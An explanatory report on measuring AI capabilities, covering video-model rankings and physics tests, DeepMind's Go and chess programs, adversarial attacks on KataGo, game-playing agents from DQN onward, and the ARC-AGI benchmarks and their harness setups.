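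People's votes are a better guide to how models compare. Visitors to the website Arena (2026) choose between two clips made from the same prompt, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. By 1 December 2026, Arena had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models.

| Year | System | Longest single clip | Arena rating, December 2026 |
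|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DVD-GAN | about 2 seconds | |
| 2024 | Sora, public version | 20 seconds | 48th of 51 |
| 2025 | Veo 3.1 | 8 seconds | 1,364 |
| 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 10 seconds | 1,514 |
| 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | 1,541 |

The clip lengths for the two Gemini models come from AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026). Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the newer model, leads Veo 3.1 by 177 points, so voters should prefer it about 73% of the time. It is also cheaper, at a median of $0.70 a clip compared with $3.20 for Veo 3.1.

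Stanford HAI notes that such votes may not track correctness, and cites research suggesting that developers can gain an advantage by privately testing several versions of a model on the site. Rankings can also differ between sites. In an early comparison reported in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 narrowly led Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 on Arena, while HappyHorse led three of the four video categories on the rival site Artificial Analysis. The gap on Arena has since grown from 16 points to 52. The broad order of the models is more reliable than a small lead at the top.

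Most video models still could not go past about 20 seconds in mid-2026, according to 机器之心's *视频AI卷向5分钟* (2026), a Chinese technology article. In longer videos, a character's face might change between shots, or the voice might change or vanish. The article describes an exception, JD.com's JoyAI-Echo, which keeps faces and voices consistent for up to five minutes. In November, the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue and music in a single pass, according to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026).

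Another approach uses an agent to manage the production. The video company Higgsfield raised its maximum video length from one minute to ten after adding OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026). The agent uses outside tools for jobs such as 3D modelling to keep the characters and scenery consistent. Users benefit from the higher limit, but some of the gain comes from these tools rather than the video model.

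### Tasks that Veo 3 never trained for

Language models learned to translate and summarise as a by-product of predicting text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether video models pick up other visual skills in a similar way. They gave Google's Veo 3 a first frame and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video. For example, a video of a mouse walking through a maze to some cheese would count as a solution if the mouse never crossed a wall.

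The study used 18,384 videos. The researchers generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged themselves which ones succeeded. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts and outlined the edges in a picture in 11. It solved a simple 4-by-4 sudoku in 8, moved a mouse to a piece of cheese in 2 and coloured a black-and-white photograph properly in 1.

The team measured performance more systematically on seven tasks and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, announced about five months earlier. Given ten attempts at each maze on a 5-by-5 grid, Veo 3 found a legal route at least once for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. This is strong evidence of rapid progress because the researchers checked the routes automatically. Specialised systems were still ahead on some tasks. In edge detection, Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, while the best dedicated system scored 0.90.

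Allowing ten attempts can make a result look better than it is. In another test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine. It got the number right at least once in ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures, but random guessing would do so for 69% (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69). On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 did worse than chance, and more attempts didn't help, which suggests a systematic mistake.

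Veo's success rate at completing a random pattern symmetrically ranged from 4% to 68% across ten phrasings of the prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A language model also rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, and it probably solved the sudoku. The team found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks from the picture alone, so the video model probably solved those itself.

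### Whether video models have learned physics

Some of Veo 3's videos appear to reflect knowledge of physics. A bottle cap released in water floated in 7 of 12 videos, and a rock sank in 10 of 12. When a giant glass sphere rolled through a room, the view through it was correctly upside down in 11 of 12 videos, and the reflection in a metal sphere was correctly upright in all 12. No one had programmed these rules into the model. Google says the later Gemini Omni has a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids.

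Yet the same study also includes videos with obvious physical errors. A falling glass didn't break, and turned upright after landing. Two colliding objects stopped at the moment of impact, then moved together as if something were pushing them. A golf ball went through a vase neck too narrow for it. In 11 of 12 videos, a person used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium, but in 10 of those 11 the tool or hand passed through the glass.

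Such examples don't show how often models break physical laws, and people and other models are unreliable judges of this. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) warn in *PhyGround* that bias and fatigue affect human raters, and that a single overall score hides which laws a model breaks. They score video models separately on 13 physical laws. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged videos in one test, it correctly answered 88.4% of the questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics.

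That last result comes from *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures the videos directly. Each of its 40 tasks tests a relationship that doesn't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, if air resistance is negligible. Software tracks the ball, measures both lengths in pixels and compares their ratio with 1/4. In another task, two pendulums of equal length but different weight should take the same time to swing back and forth.

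The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. The field included Seedance 2.5, which was joint fifth on Arena's rating, but none of Google's models. The score is also not the percentage of laws obeyed:

score = 0.15 × visual consistency + 0.85 × physics

If consistency falls below 80, the physics score counts as zero. A video with consistency of 75 and perfect physics would score only 11, while one with 85 for consistency and 50 for physics would score 55. Some of the missing points may come from objects that flickered or changed shape, which is also a failure to show how real objects behave.

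The deeper disagreement is over whether a model that gets the physics right has learned a general rule or is imitating similar scenes from its training videos. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training video models on simulated balls whose motion followed simple laws. The models did very well on situations like those in training. Outside that range they failed, tending to copy the closest training example instead of applying the law, and using larger networks didn't fix this.

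Those were small models trained on simulations, so the result may not carry over to the systems of 2026, but it fits what Veo 3 got right and wrong. Videos of rocks sinking are far more common than videos of a ball too big for the neck of a vase. Current models have learned a lot about how common events look, which is often enough for a film. A robot that used generated video to plan its movements would also need the distances and timings to be right, and Gao and colleagues found that they often aren't.

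## Go and chess

Chess and Go are games for two players who both see the whole board, and neither involves luck. The rules decide who has won, so researchers can measure a program's strength without labeled data or human votes. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. No program beat a top professional at Go in an even match until 2016, when AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, defeated Lee Sedol of South Korea.

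### Why Deep Blue's methods failed at Go

A classical chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, forming a branching structure called a game tree. The program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the positions it has reached. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical scoring formula, which adds up points for features that grandmasters designed, such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the king and how freely the pieces can move. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

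Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work by skipping branches that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has already calculated that one move leads to an even position. If it then finds that a second move would lose its queen to some reply, it can drop that move without examining the other replies.

Go has a far bigger game tree than chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible games. In Go, the usual estimates are 250 moves and 150 turns, or about 10³⁶⁰ games. No computer could search either tree to the end, and Go's larger choice of moves makes even a short search much harder. Without pruning, looking six turns ahead means scoring 1.8 billion positions in chess and 240 trillion in Go.

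Scoring positions was as big an obstacle. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. All the stones are alike, so counting them reveals little, and the value of one stone may depend on others across the board. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no one found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions.

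### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which Arena uses to rank video models, also measure the strength of chess and Go players. The formula that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put the Elo rating of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 at about 3,100, and that of the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3,700. With a 600-point gap, the Elo formula gives the later version a 1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)), or about 97%, chance of beating the earlier one.

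Software finds the ratings that best fit the results of many games. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so 2,000 on one website may not represent the same strength as 2,000 on another. Because each player has just one rating, the formula implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often.

### AlphaGo's networks and tree search

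AlphaGo replaced the hand-written scoring formula with two neural networks. For any position, the policy network gives each move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from thousands of games between amateurs and professionals.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the networks to decide which branches to explore. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every position along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

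Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated chance of winning in earlier simulations that tried the move, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose a move from this position, and n is the number of those that chose this move. DeepMind's programs share this general form, though the details vary. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly as N grows.

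Suppose 100 simulations have chosen a move from the current position. Move A has been the choice in 79 of them, with an average of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.4. Move B has been the choice in 19, with an average of 0.52 and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives

A: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.66

B: 0.52 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.71

The next simulation tries B because the search has explored it less. It keeps choosing moves in this way until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds that position and runs the networks on it. If the estimated chance of winning there is 0.40, B's average falls to (19 × 0.52 + 0.40)/20 = 0.514, and its count rises to 20. The program updates the moves further down the path in the same way. When its time runs out, it plays the move that the most simulations chose.

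AlphaGo also ran a rollout from each new position, playing fast, partly random moves to the end of the game, and combined the result with the value network's estimate. This system beat Lee four games to one.

### Removing human games, special design and the rules

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random parameters and used no human games. It learned by self-play, in which a program plays both sides and trains on the resulting games. DeepMind replaced the policy and value networks with a single network that had two outputs, and dropped the rollouts.

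Self-play works because the search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training pushes the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner, by lowering

error = (z − v)² − sum of π × log p over all moves

Here z is the result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the share of simulations that chose it and p is the network's probability. If the network gave a move 30% and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training raises the 30%. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. (The full formula has an extra term that keeps the parameters small.)

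Later in 2017, AlphaZero removed most of the design specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected, which isn't true in chess. AlphaZero didn't use this fact, and it learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with almost identical settings and a separate network for each. In chess it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-written scoring formula, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the network must have directed the search to much better branches. However, the two programs ran on different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from the method.

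AlphaZero still used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, while MuZero (2019) learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers, a second takes those numbers and a possible move and produces a new set, and a third uses each set to predict good moves and the winner. The network is trained only to make accurate predictions, so the numbers don't have to describe a legal board. MuZero trained on sequences of only five imagined moves and searches of a tenth of a second, but in Go it performed about as well as a search that used the real rules, even when both had ten seconds. The same method learned to play Atari video games.

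In the table, TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and the ratings are approximate values from DeepMind's charts.

| Year | System | Match result | Go rating | Training time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,700 | | 48 TPUs to play |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 | 4,800 | | 4 TPUs to play |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after 3 days | over 5,000 after 40 days | 40 days | 4 TPUs to play |
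| 2017 | AlphaZero | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go | | 34 hours for Go, 9 for chess | 5,064 TPUs to train, 4 to play |
| 2019 | MuZero | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go | | 1 million training steps | 1,016 TPUs to train |

The training times were short partly because many chips were used. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its self-play games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the same number of games.

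### Human games, search and the simulator

The series shows that a program can become the strongest Go player in the world without human examples. It is weaker evidence that human examples hold programs back. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary in which the computer scientist Satinder Singh argued that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than human knowledge can. But AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in several ways, including the design of its network. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, and it reached a rating of about 4,800. Most of the rise from 3,700 to over 5,000 therefore came before DeepMind dropped the human games.

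Tree search remained essential because it gave the network better moves to imitate during self-play training than the network would have chosen alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that longer searches made MuZero much stronger at Go throughout training. Some networks now need search less once trained. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a network from the chess program Leela that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching.

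All these systems also depended on a simulator, a program that applies the game's rules and identifies the winner without error. AlphaZero used one to play 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. MuZero didn't use the simulator in its search, but still needed it in training to supply the legal moves at each turn and the final result. Few tasks outside games allow so much practice so easily, or such reliable scoring of every attempt.

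### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. With enough search, it is far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

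The first attack took advantage of a technicality in the scoring rules. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but lost all 1,000 test games once the researchers barred KataGo from making such passes.

They then trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour. Training the attacker took about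 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, each against a newly trained attacker. The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with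 a Vision Transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional filters processing small areas of the board.

| Program | Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More positions, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
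| New program | Vision Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of practice, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Yet none of the defences made the program as reliable as a person, who can easily learn to avoid the trap. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

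Elo ratings can't represent this weakness. A 97% win rate would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, but even amateurs beat the attacker. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's results against people playing ordinary Go, but it doesn't mean that no person can beat the program or that its mistakes are smaller than a person's.

### Chess by language models

General language models learned chess much later than specialised programs and still play it far worse. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated models by their results against a chess program with adjustable strength. Only OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, scored above the average chess.com player's rating of 611.

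By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2,071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2,201. These ratings use the scale of another website, Lichess, so they can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures. Still, the models had gone from mostly losing to average online players to playing at the level of strong amateurs. The median grandmaster is rated 2,730 in fast games on Lichess. The Elo formula gives Gemini about a 5% chance against such a player and GPT-5.6-Sol about 2%, though newer models may do better.

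Bhaskar and colleagues also built Queen, a much smaller language model that explains its moves in words. They connected Leela's chess network to an ordinary language model and trained the connection so that the language model could use what Leela's network computes about the board. Queen then improved through a loop similar to AlphaZero's. In each round it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and trained on the result. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. Much of Queen's knowledge of chess comes from Leela, so its strength is poor evidence of what a language model can learn about the game from text.

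## Video games, from Atari to games never seen before

Unlike chess and Go, video games often hide part of the situation, keep moving while the player decides, and can take thousands of actions to win. From 2013, researchers trained neural networks to play them one game at a time, with huge amounts of practice. By late 2026, general language models were winning some games the first time they played them.

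### How DQN learned Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, such as points, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Training doesn't require examples of the right move. But a reward may come long after the actions that led to it, so the training method has to identify which actions those were.

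DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned this way from the picture on the screen. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tried it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, in 2013, and on 49 games in 2015. A convolutional network takes in the last four screens so that it can tell which way things are moving. Each screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, the network outputs a number, Q, that estimates how many points the program will collect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later points counting slightly less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes acts at random to look for something better.

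No answer key lists the correct values of Q, so training builds a target from the reward and the network's own estimate one step later:

target = reward + 0.99 × highest Q on the next screen

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose the network gives "left" a Q of 5.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the best action on the next screen also has a Q of 5.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, so training raises the estimate for "left" towards 5.95. That raises the target for the previous screen, and over millions of updates the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the points they led to.

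Atari results use a human-normalised score:

score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional games tester gets 100. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a scaled score of 1,327. DQN's scaled score was at least 75 in 29 of the 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN trained a new network for each game on the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

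DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The player earns no points until reaching a key, which requires climbing down ladders, jumping to a rope and getting past a rolling skull. Random actions almost never got that far, so DQN had no reward to learn from.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on every game in the standard set of 57 Atari games. It gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens and learned how much exploring each game needed. MuZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, had a higher average score on the same games despite getting 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, because very high scores on easy games can outweigh a zero on a hard one. The human baseline was modest, though. Agent57 earned about 9,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, roughly twice the baseline, while the human record is above 1.2 million.

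### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the area near its own units. OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against itself. It lost two exhibition matches to professionals in August 2018, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and left out some items. The program received the state of the game as a list of numbers, so it didn't have to interpret the screen.

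DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army while scouting for an opponent they mostly can't see. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won ten out of ten games against two professionals. That version could take in all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera. A version that used the camera lost a live game to one of the same players. By October, a new version with a camera and a limit on its rate of actions ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. It had started by imitating human games, then trained in a league that included programs built only to find its weaknesses.

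DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2023, learned to predict what would follow each action and practiced mostly on predicted outcomes. It was the first program to collect a diamond in Minecraft without human examples. Collecting one takes about a dozen steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. The program earned a reward at each step, and the researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game. They used the same settings for more than 150 tasks but trained DreamerV3 from scratch on each.

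| Year | System | Result | Practice, as playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | At least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games | 38 days per game |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 | 45,000 years |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | Above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players | Up to 200 years per network, in the January version |
| 2020 | Agent57 | Above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games | About 40 years on the slowest game |
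| 2023 | DreamerV3 | First Minecraft diamond without human examples | About 17 days before the first diamond |

### Chollet's objection

Critics have long objected that such systems owe their skill to far more practice than any human could get, in one case 45,000 years, at the same game they are tested on. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with enough practice or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making a system that can handle a different one. He therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

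OG's defeat was real, but the objection limits what we can conclude from it about other tasks. OpenAI Five's record supports the objection. When OpenAI let the public play against the program for a few days, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row. The program could not adapt in response because its training had ended.

### Slay the Spire and NetHack

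General language models have begun to win video games without being trained specifically on each one. In Slay the Spire, players climb a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards they build along the way, and a single death ends the run. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark, SpireClimb, in which a model plays the game by looking at the screen and clicking. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models could barely finish the game at first, but within six months they were winning more than 90% of their runs at base difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

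The models' training data may include a great deal about Slay the Spire, which came out nearly a decade ago, so Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026, which the data covers less. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. This makes it unlikely that memorised advice explains the whole result. The win rate is higher than in the original game, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier, so the increase doesn't mean that the model plays the new game better.

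A specialised program is still much stronger. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a hobby project that used AlphaZero's methods to train a network from scratch on 13.8 million games, in about a month on a desktop computer. The network won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest difficulty with one of the game's characters. Amber Eye has never played any other game, and it gets the state of the game through a software connection, so it doesn't have to find the right place to click.

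NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 with hundreds of ways to die, is harder to finish. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won it on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had carefully built software to help language models play, but they still struggled. This time the model wrote its own supporting software, including files for its notes. It also had access to the game's source code, so the win is better evidence that it can carry out a very long plan than that it can work out unfamiliar rules.

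### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to go with the 2019 paper. It's a set of visual puzzles rather than a video game. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

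In one public example, the first grids show green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second grids are identical except that the space inside each loop is yellow. The test-taker then gets a new grid of green lines and must get every cell right when colouring it. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as what an object is or the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle uses its own rule, so memorising the solution to one shouldn't help with the next.

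Larger language models barely improved on these puzzles at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded that now runs the tests. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write out long working before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later reported that o3's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the puzzle format was not new to it.

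ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30 in the first version. ARC Prize also holds a yearly contest for programs that run offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the winner scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, when three other teams also passed the 85% prize threshold.

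*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the 2026 entries, an open language model compressed to run on four modest graphics cards. Several copies of the model each write programs to turn the first grid of every pair into the second and test them on the examples. A further step inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many small design and training choices.

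These gains may partly be another case of skill that comes from extensive practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. The test puzzles are secret, but if the model has trained on enough similar ones, few of them will be new to it. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colour codes, though the prompt had given only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much this raised its score.

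### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. No one tells the player the rules or the goal.

In one public game, the player steers a block through a maze. Stepping on certain tiles changes a pattern shown elsewhere on the screen, and the level ends when the block reaches the exit with the pattern the exit requires. A newcomer learns these rules by trying things and watching what changes. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. To make it hard to win by guessing, the designers generally required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for some of the easy first levels.

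The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. For each level, they ranked the people who completed it by number of actions and took the middle result, such as the third of five, as the human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%, though in practice the testers stop a model at five times the typical human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and total 15. A model that completes the first four levels in twice the baseline number of actions and fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 25% / 15, or about 17%.

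At launch, ARC Prize reported that people could solve 100% of the games while the best models scored under 1%, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten testers for each game finished it. The models' figure is an efficiency score, on which an ordinary person would fall well short of 100%, partly because unfinished levels count as zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the best models in March scored far below even that.

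Scores stayed near zero for another couple of months, then rose sharply. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% before the rise, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
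| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. On the standard setup, the test cost $48,090 at medium effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because thinking more per move let the model finish in fewer moves.

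### What the standard and adapted setups measure

A language model can't play a game by itself. Other software, often called a harness, has to send it each new screen, pass its chosen action to the game and decide how much of the earlier play to include in its input. The two columns of scores come from runs that included different amounts of earlier play.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief comments on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too.

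The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's own products work this way. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The software around GPT-6 Astra explains the 37-point gap between its two scores, but not the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore only half right to attribute Astra's 99.9% to that software. Sol also ran with its reasoning kept and its record condensed, and it scored only 38.3% on games that the designers had made easier. On the standard setup, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol.

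The adapter also differs from software that tells a model how to play. A team at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained its designers' knowledge of the first kind of game, which didn't help with the other. ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and is closer to letting a person remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

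The standard setup is still fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The effect of an adapter isn't limited to OpenAI's models. In Faisal's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost clearly. The adapted score is a better guide to what a model can do in the form people use.

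### What first-contact success leaves open

The old objection about practice applies much less to ARC-AGI-3, because its scored games are secret and models get one short encounter with each. Developers can still build thousands of similar games for training, as they can with the puzzles, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Such training is less effective because the private games use different mechanics from the public ones. Models also improved at Slay the Spire and NetHack over the same months, which practice on small grid games is unlikely to explain.

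Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but denied that it proved general intelligence. Marcus asked how robust the model's rule-building is and expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite end to each level, so a high score can't show how well the model would handle such tasks.

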